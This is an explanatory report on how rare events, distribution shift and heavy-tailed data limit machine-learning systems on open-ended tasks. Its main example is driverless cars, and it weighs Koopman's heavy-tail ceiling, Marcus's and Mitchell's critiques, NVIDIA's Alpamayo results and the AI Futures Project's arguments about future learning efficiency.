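# How far rare events and unfamiliar situations limit AI on open-ended real-world tasks

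## Rare events, distribution shift and open-ended tasks

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, driverless taxis and many robots work this way. How well they perform depends on how closely the situations they face resemble those in their examples, and unrecorded situations keep arising, such as a burst main flooding a street or a customer making a request that no customer has made before. Researchers and engineers disagree about how far such events limit what AI can do on roads, in homes and among people. They also use the same few terms in different senses.

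### The training distribution

The *training distribution* is the range of situations in a system's training data and how often each one occurs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well on average. A situation that makes up half the data therefore has far more influence than one that makes up a millionth of it. If the data contains no examples of a situation, training doesn't penalise wrong outputs for it, so the system's behaviour there depends on how it fit the other examples and may be sensible or absurd.

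A car that must choose a safe speed from camera images might be trained on data from dry days and wet days. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* draws such data as two clusters of points, then adds a point between them for a damp road after rain and another far outside them for a flood. Both new points are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning that the training data contained few or no examples like them, but the flood is the more serious problem. The car may treat a damp road as fully dry or fully wet, and the second mistake does little harm. In a flood, a car that follows the pattern in its data (the wetter the road, the lower the speed) would drive through slowly when it should stop. In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detected flood water, slowed down and carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator.

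Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the training data, whereas a system's *operating domain* is the set of places and conditions in which it is permitted to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car built for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the car may never have learned it because so few training images show it. A company can deal with Chinese signs by keeping the car out of China. It can also forbid driving in floods, but that rule works only if the car, or someone watching the weather, recognises a flood.

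Even deciding what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) is hard for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers train these models in stages, first on a vast body of text or images and later on example instructions and human preferences. A coding request in an odd format can resemble data from the first stage but not the second, so the model may fail to follow the instruction even if it has the knowledge to do so. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a seemingly new problem was new to the model that solved it.

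### Shifted inputs, shifted answers and missing events

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in. In this example, the input x is the image of the road, and the right response y is the safe speed.

In a *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs, p(x), change, while the right answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a self-driving car picks a wrong speed on 1% of dry roads and 10% of wet ones. In a city where nine roads in ten are dry, it is wrong 1.9% of the time. In a city where seven in ten are wet, it is wrong 7.3% of the time, although neither the car nor the correct speed for any road has changed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

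A *concept shift* is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the right answer for a given input changes. Worn tyres would produce one, because the same image of a wet road would now call for a lower speed. Old data then becomes misleading, and adding more of it makes matters worse. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a software version for *agents*, AI systems that take a sequence of actions towards a goal, using tools or a body. In training, one tool returned a value multiplied by 0.5. In the test, the tool kept its interface, but its description now gave a factor of 0.1. An agent that relied on the memorised rule would get the answer wrong.

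Whether a change counts as a concept shift depends partly on what the system can observe. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes traffic lights that respond to the number of vehicles in each lane. If the city's wider traffic pattern changes, the same count can be followed by quite different traffic over the next few minutes. A controller that could also observe the surrounding streets might receive different inputs before and after the change, whereas this one receives the same input. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies "concept shift" to the appearance of new categories. In this report, the term always means a change in the right answer for a given input.

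The usual measure of concept shift is not well defined for the flood. It takes each input, compares the right answer under training conditions with the right answer in use, and averages the differences. But the training data contains no floods, so it does not determine what the right answer for one would be under training conditions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the average is then arbitrary, because it can take different values without contradicting anything in the data. They instead pair the situations met in use with nearby training situations and compare the right answers within each pair. The pairing uses optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. A flood would pair mainly with the wettest roads in the training data, and would be measured as far from them in both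 its appearance and the speed it requires.

A *tail event* has always been part of the real-world distribution, so it involves no shift, but it is so rare that the training data may miss it. Spilled oil occasionally makes dry roads slick, for example, but a car could collect dry-day data for months without driving over any. Koopman compares this to learning about the Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a million tickets have about a 0.3% chance of including a grand prize winner. Without one, a learner with only that sample would have no evidence that such prizes exist. In general, an event with probability p per trial is absent from n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An event that happens once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a million miles of data.

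More data of the same kind helps with tail events, though slowly, while a covariate shift calls for data from the place where the system will work. A flood is a tail event in a town that floods once a decade, but it is part of a covariate shift for a car trained in the desert and now used on the coast.

Rare events are a worry when they form a *heavy tail*, a distribution in which rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they matter, even though each alone would matter little. Ten thousand kinds of event, each expected once in ten billion miles, add up to one event every million miles. One reason to expect a heavy tail, given in the forum post *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, is that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. Thirty yes-or-no features of a street scene allow more than a billion combinations. This count overstates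 the difficulty, since most combinations do not change what a driver should do. How heavy the tail of driving is remains an empirical question, and Koopman (2018) put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide for a NASA workshop.

Combinations also account for the hardest sort of *edge case*, a situation that the training data under-represents. Koopman's example combines a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which appear in any decent set of training data. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The training data may lack this combination and the clues that settle its meaning, such as high-visibility clothing or a pole resting on the roadway.

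An edge case in this sense can be common in the world. People in heavy winter coats are an edge case for a car that has only driven in summer. Some engineers use the term more narrowly. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body BSI, uses "edge case" only for a single rare value and calls a rare combination a "corner case". The broader sense is more useful here because the narrower one would exclude the worker with the stop sign.

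### Nines, and what an average leaves out

Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. Each added nine, as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, cuts failures to a tenth.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million attempts | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 99% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 99.9% |

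The last column shows why long tasks need more nines than short ones. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that one failure spoils the whole task. Real agents can do better than this by noticing and correcting mistakes, but they can also do worse. Lv and colleagues point out that a bad result enters the history on which an agent bases its later choices, so one error can cause others.

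A reliability figure given as a number of nines means little without its unit. A car that fails on one trip in a thousand has a very different level of reliability from one that fails on one mile in a thousand. The kind of failure matters too. The US aviation regulator uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites as a model of how safety engineers think. That target is equivalent to nine nines per flight hour, but it applies only to catastrophic errors.

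An average failure rate counts every failure equally, however severe. Suppose one car fails on 1% of trips, always by stopping needlessly, which does 1 unit of harm. A second car fails on only 0.1% of trips, but one in ten of those failures is a drive into deep water, which does 10,000 units of harm. Over a million trips, the first car does 10,000 units of harm and the second does about a million, a hundred times as much. Rabanser and colleagues account for severity as safety engineers do, by multiplying the probability of a harmful act by its expected severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because a blended average would make an agent look fine even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused catastrophic harm the other 1%.

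An average can also mislead because developers commonly test a system on examples set aside from the same collection that supplied the training data. If that collection contains no floods, the test won't either, and the score won't measure how the system handles them. This practice assumes that training, testing and use all draw on one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the "closed-world assumption". *Reliability* is therefore distinct from the average score, and covers how consistently a system succeeds, how it copes with changed conditions, and how bad its failures are.

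### Open-ended tasks

An *open-ended task* is one whose possible situations nobody can list in advance and whose success is hard to score automatically. A task can meet one of these conditions without the other. A theorem prover may face an endless supply of new statements, but a proof checker can check each result automatically. Similarly, nobody can list everything that may appear on the road, but a computer can score many driving outcomes, such as collisions and arrival times.

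*Work Agents* (2026) describes a scale that runs from tasks where the request specifies every relevant object, rule and person, as in a reading comprehension test, to tasks where the agent has to discover them while working. Wang and colleagues call a setting open-ended if its designers cannot list or bound the shifts that may occur, and they conclude that no method with a scope fixed at design time can cover it. This rules out a guarantee of coverage, but only experiments can establish how often a system will respond well to shifts its designers did not list.

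The results of open-ended tasks are also hard to judge. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that success is often ambiguous and has several dimensions, so a response can satisfy part of a request and miss the rest. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, add that such work usually lacks a simple pass mark and needs an expert's time to assess. This affects training as well as testing, because developers improve a system most easily where a computer can check its answers.

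Cleaning a hospital is a physical example. A robot has to handle spills, trailing cables and equipment that someone moved overnight, and decide whether to work around a sleeping patient or come back later. Running a small shop is a social example. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put the model Claude in charge of an office shop with real customers, stock and money. Customers can haggle, joke or lie. Profit is easy to count, but it may take months to learn whether a particular discount was wise. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds the same difficulty in strategic decisions generally.

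### Three views

The *limit view*, which Koopman holds about driving, is that there are so many rare events that they will, for the foreseeable future, cap the reliability of systems that learn from examples. The *transfer view*, which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025, is that general-purpose models have enough common sense to handle scenes they haven't trained on, such as a person waving traffic down a road. The *gradual view*, which draws on Karpathy's reply and his five years leading self-driving work at Tesla, is that reliability keeps improving, but each further nine (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about as much work as the last, and developers must do that work separately in each field.

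## The case that rare events cap reliability

The argument that rare events cap reliability begins with a calculation about testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman (2018) asked what a developer would gain from a billion miles of road tests, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He chose that distance because, if a car has one critical mishap per 100 million miles, testers must drive 300 million to a billion miles to measure the rate.

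### A billion miles of testing

Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise, an event it mishandles, once per million miles. A billion miles of testing then produces about 1,000 surprises, and engineers repair the cause of each. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, each occurs once per 100 billion miles, and the test reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing those lowers the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling.

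The same arithmetic covers the cases in between. If there are K equally common kinds of surprise and one surprise occurs every m miles on average, the probability that a given kind stays unseen through N miles of testing is about e^(−N/(Km)). If engineers fix every kind they see, the average distance between surprises grows from m to about m × e^(N/(Km)).

| Kinds of surprise | Average sightings of each kind in a billion miles | Share of kinds seen | Miles per surprise after all fixes |
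|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.01 million |

The benefit drops sharply once there are more kinds than the test has surprises. Cutting the rate to a tenth takes about 2.3 × K × m miles, which is 230 million miles for 100 kinds and 230 billion for 100,000. Each further tenfold cut takes the same distance again, so even this unfavourable case resembles the gradual view's rule that each extra nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. But this assumes that all kinds are equally common, which isn't true of real events.

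### The chance that the next event is new

Before any repairs, a car facing 100 kinds of surprise and a car facing 100,000 have the same failure rate, but the first car's surprises repeat far more often. A log of 1,000 surprises from the first car contains each kind about ten times. In a log of the same length from the second car, about 990 entries record a kind that appears only once.

The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next event will be of a new kind at roughly the share of recorded events whose kind appears exactly once. That share is almost zero with 100 kinds and about 99% with 100,000. Because the estimate counts events rather than kinds, a log with 900 cyclists and 100 other events, each of a different kind, gives 10%, although 100 of its 101 kinds appear only once.

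The share of events in a log that occurred only once estimates the chance that the next event will be new. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) gives one way to see why. If we remove one event from the log and treat it as the next to arrive, it is new only if no other entry matches it. Repeating this for every entry gives the share that occurred only once. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. *STADS* applies it to software testing, where it estimates the chance that the next automatically generated input will reveal something that no earlier input did.

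The Good-Turing estimate has limits. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can learn the unseen probability to within a small percentage error for every possible distribution. Good-Turing does achieve this for heavy tails that roughly follow a power law, so it works in the situation that worries Koopman. It also assumes that events are independent. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, concede that this can be unrealistic, since each word in a sentence depends on the words before it. Road events cluster too, because one storm can flood many streets at once. Finally, the estimate gives the frequency of new events but not how much harm they will do.

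### When some kinds are much rarer than others

In a more realistic model, frequencies fall with rank. One such model is a *power law*, where the frequency of the r-th most common kind is proportional to r^(−α), with α greater than 1. A smaller α gives a heavier tail, meaning that more of the total probability lies far down the list. At α = 2, the tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common, while at α = 1.25 it is only about 18 times rarer.

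After n observations, a learner has probably met most kinds whose frequency is above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/α) kinds on the list. The combined frequency of the rest, which is the probability of meeting an unseen kind, shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−1/α)). Hutter (2021) derives the same result in *Learning Curve Theory*, where frequencies proportional to rank^(−(a+1)) give an error proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)). Setting a = α − 1 makes the two formulas identical. Simulated data matched his prediction closely except at very small n.

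To cut the unseen probability to a tenth, the learner must multiply its data by 10^(α/(α−1)), which is 100 at α = 2, 1,000 at α = 1.5 and 100,000 at α = 1.25. The next tenfold cut multiplies the data by the same factor again. At α = 1.25, a company that began with a million miles would need 100 billion for the first cut and ten quadrillion for the second. Under a power law, each nine therefore requires many times more data than the one before, whereas the amount per nine is steady in Koopman's example.

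There is some evidence for power laws in language. Hutter found that word frequencies in a sample from a book very closely followed a power law with α near 1. The formula fails at that value, because frequencies proportional to 1/rank cannot add up to 1 over an endless list. The list must therefore be finite, and once a learner has seen most of the rarest words, its error falls much faster. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat a language model's abilities as separate skills, learned in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. They tentatively find that the frequencies of these skills also roughly follow a power law. Neither result gives a value of α for driving, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

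### How much one lesson covers

Hutter's learner is a lookup table that stores every example with its answer. It repeats the answer when the same input comes back and counts as wrong on anything new. Hutter calls this "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies chatbots and most driverless cars. The power-law result applies to a system's reliability only if the system, like the table, fails on every kind of event it hasn't already seen.

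Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, give a formula that shows how much depends on this premise. Let B be the probability that a system meets a situation with too few training examples. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on familiar situations + B × accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose 5% of situations are unfamiliar and the system is right 99.9% of the time on the rest. If it always fails on the unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy is 94.9%. If it gets 90% of them right, its overall accuracy is 99.4%, and if it gets 99% right, almost 99.9%. The share of unfamiliar situations limits overall accuracy only to the extent that the system does badly on them.

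B also depends on how finely someone divides the world into situations. Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability fell on situations with fewer than five examples, in both movement data from wearable sensors and a set of 275 hospital admissions. In one of their movement datasets, sorting by activity alone gave 14 situations, while adding sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78. A system that correctly ignores tilt does not need separate examples for each angle, so the finer count would exaggerate its blind spot.

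Rarity and difficulty are also distinct in driving. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), "not every rare case is difficult, even if not seen during development". Some cases are hard for reasons other than rarity, such as when a pedestrian is almost completely hidden from a sensor. Koopman blurs this distinction in more recent writing by treating any mistake by a driverless car, equipment defects aside, as by definition an edge case that its training under-represented. Under that definition, a list of mistakes cannot be evidence that rarity caused them.

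His billion-mile example needs a weaker premise than Hutter's lookup table does. It counts only events that the car mishandles, so the starting figure of one surprise per million miles already includes any skill the car has with unfamiliar events. But the example does assume that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If each repair instead covered 1,000 kinds, the 100,000 kinds would require only 100 separate lessons, each would come up about ten times in testing, and the result would be the top row of the table. If each repair covered 100 kinds, there would be 1,000 lessons, and the car would end up at 2.7 million miles per surprise.

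Reliability therefore depends on how many separate lessons the car needs, which may be far fewer than the situations it can meet. A car that learns not to enter water of unknown depth, rather than only to stop at one flooded underpass, is also ready for a burst main or a swollen ford. Koopman accepted part of this point in 2018. The abstract of his paper on the ceiling, posted as *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, recommends using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations.

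Broader lessons don't necessarily remove the heavy tail. Hutter notes that nearly the same mathematics applies if a learner sorts similar inputs into fixed groups and treats all inputs in a group alike. If the groups follow a power law with the same α, broad lessons give the learner a head start, but each additional nine of reliability still multiplies the data needed by the same factor.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) uses artificial data from a layered grammar, in which rules turn a category into parts and each part into smaller parts. Some rules are much rarer than others. A neural network that learns a rule can use it in combinations missing from the training data. Even so, when networks had to name the category, their error eventually fell at a rate set by the rarity of the rules, and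 the layers mainly determined how much data the networks needed before that decline began. When the task was to predict the next symbol, as language models do, the theory predicted that the structure of the grammar would set the long-run rate of improvement and the rarity of the rules would affect only the details. Rare rules can therefore determine how fast a network that learns reusable rules improves on one task but not on another, even when the data comes from the same kind of grammar.

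### Why the lessons might stay narrow

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that neural networks generalise well near their training examples and badly far from them. He bases this on experiments from the 1990s in which three-layer networks made absurd errors on very simple problems that were far enough from the training data. He attributes the errors to the "localism" of the training process and thinks the same weakness persists in much larger networks.

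Marcus's main driving example is a crash involving an overturned double trailer. He quotes Koopman's explanation that the system had no training pictures of a trailer in that position, whereas a person would have seen that something big was blocking the road. Marcus wants cars to have an abstract rule, "don't run into big things", that applies to any large object in any position. He compares it to the English past-tense rule, which lets anyone who knows to add "-ed" form "outgorbacheved" without having heard a similar verb. He therefore favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules of this kind.

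The argument is strong against a network working alone but weaker against a larger system that contains one. Marcus points out that calculators never fail at the long multiplications that language models get wrong. A chatbot that passes these to a calculator avoids the problem, so a limit on networks need not limit the products built around them. For a self-driving car, a rule against hitting large objects is easy to write, but the car still has to work out from its sensors that something large is ahead, and it can fail at that step when the object is unusual. A sensor that measures distance directly may help, since it can detect an obstacle without identifying it.

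Marcus's own examples also show that the boundary moves. In a 2016 interview reprinted in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he named snow and rain as difficult conditions for driverless cars. By 2023 he wrote that they were less of a problem but that other edge cases remained, and he cited a driverless car that had just got stuck in wet concrete. "There's always something new," he concluded. That is true, but the risk depends on how often something new happens and how badly the car responds.

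Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a different difficulty in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). A person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks. Mitchell argues that this is not so for today's AI, which can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks almost the same to a person, an unevenness commonly called jagged intelligence. If she is right, testers cannot safely assume that a system that copes with one flooded street will cope with the next. They have to test more situations separately, as in the lower rows of Koopman's table.

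Some of her evidence concerns variations on known problems. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic questions, such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average, and every model they tested did much worse. Those models are older than today's, so the result shows that this type of failure occurs, but not how common it still is. In another case, a network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one. Its high score on pictures from the same source hid the fact that this association would be useless in a clinic that always included rulers in its photographs, or never did.

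Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She extends the point from tasks to whole jobs, arguing that most jobs require someone to see how tasks relate and to adapt when circumstances change, which tests of single tasks don't measure. She is mainly warning against predicting performance at work from test scores. Her argument does not establish how reliable the systems could eventually become.

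### New events and failed repairs

Koopman complicates his 2018 example by noting that the world keeps changing, so new kinds of event appear while engineers are fixing the old ones. He adds that good driving also depends on local knowledge, such as knowing that residents put out chairs to reserve parking spaces, that students rush across a busy road just before lectures start, and that a driver making a "Pittsburgh left" turns across oncoming traffic the moment the light goes green.

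The failure rate per mile can fall even if the world keeps changing. Suppose change produces 200 new kinds of unsafe surprise a year, and engineers fix each one across the whole fleet as soon as any car meets it. In the long run, the fleet will average no more than 200 surprises a year, however far it drives. That is at most one per five million miles if the fleet drives a billion miles a year, and one per 50 million if it drives ten billion. Larger fleets will therefore have lower failure rates as long as the extra miles don't bring many new kinds of surprise. Expansion into new cities may well bring them, and Koopman expects more trouble from edge cases as robotaxi services grow.

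Retraining also may not repair a fault, as apparently happened when a school district tried to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that the cause is *end-to-end* learning, in which a single trained system turns camera images into driving decisions. Such a system can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering effort, but it may be hard to find the training data that will correct a fault.

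Failed repairs would matter even in the favourable case. With 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing reveals almost all of them. But if one repair in ten fails, the car meets a surprise about every ten million miles instead of every 22 billion. Engineers can try again, but if a fault appears only once per 100 million miles, they have few chances to check on the road whether the new repair worked. Koopman thinks artificially generated training data will help with some unusual combinations, though probably not enough.

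### Impractical or impossible

None of these calculations sets a level of reliability that more data could never exceed. In Hutter's formula, the error keeps falling towards zero as n grows, even for a learner that only memorises. The practical limit is the money and time needed to collect the data. The only impossibility result here, from Mossel and Ohannessian, concerns estimating the probability of unseen events without assumptions about their distribution, not whether a system could handle those events.

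The abstract of Koopman's 2018 paper warns only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety through a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) frames the problem in terms of cost. It describes a hypothetical developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data, 10 million miles of road tests and 10 billion simulated miles. The recordings would miss many of the events that happen once per 100 million miles. The simulated miles would not necessarily include them either, because a simulation tests only what its designers thought of, as Koopman pointed out in his NASA slides.

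Koopman and Wagner conclude that finding enough of the unknown hazards before launch may be "economically infeasible". They still propose that a company launch its driverless cars once it has good evidence that they will be acceptably safe, and then watch closely for near misses so that it can correct faults before they cause serious crashes.

Koopman's current position is similar. He thinks nobody can catch every edge case, and that the useful question is whether developers can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is at least a decade away, "if it can be done at all", and expects driverless taxis to rely on remote human helpers in the meantime. Marcus's claim covers medicine and household robots as well as cars, but it applies only to current neural networks, and he thinks a different design could do better.

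People show that handling unseen events is possible in principle. Koopman describes driving towards a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. Something about the scene seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a leash too thin for him to see, and driving between the dog and the person would have snagged the leash. He did not need to have seen that situation before, because one lesson, to slow down when a scene looks wrong, covers a vast number of kinds of event. Koopman doubts that current systems have learned this lesson, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

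## The case that general reasoning carries over to unseen events

In Koopman's scene with the dog, only the arrangement was new. Most drivers have seen people, dogs and leashes, and can guess that a dog straining on its hind legs is tied to something. According to the transfer view, most novel events are also new arrangements of familiar parts, and a system that knows enough about those parts and how they affect one another can work out how to respond.

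### New arrangements of familiar things

The street scene with thirty yes-or-no features shows how much this could reduce what a system has to learn. A lookup table would need more than a billion examples to cover every combination. If each feature affects the right response separately, a learner needs only 30 lessons. If pairs of features also matter, as the pole and the road worker did in Koopman's stop-sign example, that adds 435 lessons, and groups of three add another 4,060. The total is still under 5,000. This reduction disappears if the right response often depends on many details at once.

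Driving systems don't have to learn about every rare hazard from driving data. Floods are rare in driving logs, but news reports and safety advice often describe what happens to cars that drive into them. A general-purpose model trained on such text may therefore have learned that moving water can carry a car away, even if its driving data contains no floods.

People seem to benefit from broad knowledge in this way. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Twenty hours at 30 miles an hour is only 600 miles, too few to encounter most of what can happen on a road, so teenagers must be relying on what they already know about how objects and people move. But driving passably is a low standard. The example shows that broad knowledge makes learning fast, but it doesn't show how reliably a new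 driver handles events that happen once in a million miles.

### How Alpamayo turns a scene into a path

The chip company NVIDIA built its Alpamayo driving models around the idea that general reasoning carries over to unseen events. These *vision-language-action models* take in camera images, write text about the scene and produce a path for the car. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA made an early version.

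The starting point was Cosmos-Reason, a model that handles images and text. NVIDIA had trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to give it physical common sense, and then on 100,000 driving examples. The argument that general reasoning carries over to unseen events relies on the general knowledge gained from this training.

NVIDIA next taught the model to explain driving decisions, using 700,000 video clips with written explanations. Human labellers first watched two seconds of video and noted anything that might matter, such as cones blocking part of the lane. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote down what caused it. This order discourages them from explaining a decision by something the driver had not yet seen. The plan was for people to write or check roughly a tenth of the labels. Models such as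 GPT-5 wrote the rest, so Alpamayo learned some of its reasoning from larger models.

On the road, the model receives the images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation that includes an action, such as moving right because barriers block the left of the lane. A second network uses the images, the motion and this text to turn random noise into a smooth path covering about six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the text.

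The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to the same scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another AI model grades each explanation against a reference, and a set of rules checks whether the path matches the stated action. A further score penalises collisions, jerky movement and departures from the human driver's path.

### What the tests found

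NVIDIA tested the model on recorded drives from areas it had kept out of the training data. The baseline was the same starting model, trained further on the same clips but only to produce paths. Each model proposed six paths per scene, and its error was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. Adding explanations cut the error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres in difficult scenes, or about 13%, and by about 5% in more ordinary scenes. A version that named manoeuvres without giving causes had an error of 0.928 metres in the difficult scenes, so about half of the gain came without causal explanations.

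The transfer view predicts this larger gain in harder scenes. But the test scored the best of six guesses, whereas a car must act on one. Difficult scenes are also not necessarily new, and *Alpamayo-R1* does not show that these scenes included any kind of event missing from NVIDIA's 80,000 hours of driving data.

In a second test, the model controlled a simulated car through 75 challenging 20-second scenes. NVIDIA rebuilt these from recorded drives, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The car left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the baseline. It had close encounters with other road users in 3% of scenes, compared with 4% for the baseline, a difference well within the margin of error. The average distance between close encounters that were the car's fault was also nearly the same, at 0.87 kilometres compared with 0.86. The simulation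 is evidence that explanations help a car stay on the road, but it doesn't show that they help it avoid other road users.

NVIDIA also drove a test car through city traffic and reports that it needed no human intervention. The paper gives no mileage for these drives and no comparison with the baseline, so the drives show that the model can run in a real car but not how reliable it is.

### Larger models and rarer patterns

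The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessors. It also takes input from cameras on all sides, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. NVIDIA claims in its launch announcement that the extra capacity helps the model generalise from sparse examples. The announcement gives results for LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, on which the model beat older systems such as GPT-4o. These results don't measure how the model drives in rare situations.

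The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect such an effect. In this model, networks learn the most often needed skills first. If each skill takes up about the same capacity, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many. If skill frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the rarest skill the larger network learns is 10^α times rarer than the smaller network's rarest, or about 32 times at α = 1.5. The error due to missing skills falls to 10^(−(α−1)) of its former level, or about a third at the same α.

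Later work has supported parts of this account and revised others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed, from a model of how data is structured. But it suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, not one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how error falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with longer training.

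A model need not learn the most common skills first, either. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the hypothesis that networks learn skills in order of usefulness, meaning how much each skill reduces the training error. Developers could therefore get a model to learn a rare but vital skill earlier, such as stopping for deep water, by penalising mistakes on it more heavily.

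A network still cannot learn a pattern that its data lacks. At α = 1.5, skills that are 32 times rarer need about 32 times as much data to appear equally often. The scaling argument therefore supports the transfer view most when the extra data is broad, because text and video from outside driving can supply events that driving logs miss.

In the scaling tests in *Alpamayo-R1*, increasing the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters cut its average path error by 11%. Quadrupling the number of driving clips from 500,000 to 2 million cut it by less than 1%, although that test used the smallest model and a fixed amount of training. Both figures are averages over general driving and could hide larger changes in rare scenes.

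Size is also a practical constraint. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo 2 Super mainly for data centres, where developers can use it to train smaller models that run in cars. If skills take up capacity, the smaller models have room for fewer of them, though they can leave out any that are never needed for driving.

### Why the AI 2027 authors expect the flaws to disappear

AI Futures Project responds to critics who argue that safety limits how fast a driverless car can learn from experience. It says they assume that future systems will need as much experience as present ones, or at least as much as people do. People already learn to drive from far less data than AI does, and some need much less than others. AI Futures Project sees no reason why human learning should be the limit. It makes the same argument about social knowledge, and suggests that a more efficient learner could learn a great deal from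 the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day.

On this reading, the gap between human and AI generalisation, which Melanie Mitchell treats as a weakness, is room for improvement. Ilya Sutskever said that today's models generalise far worse than people. If he is right, a system that generalised as well as people would need much less data for each new situation. Human drivers show that such a system is possible, but not that anyone will build one soon.

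This argument relies on a forecast that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that produces models capable enough to make present objections irrelevant. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two camps wrote together, records the expectation that progress will speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research.

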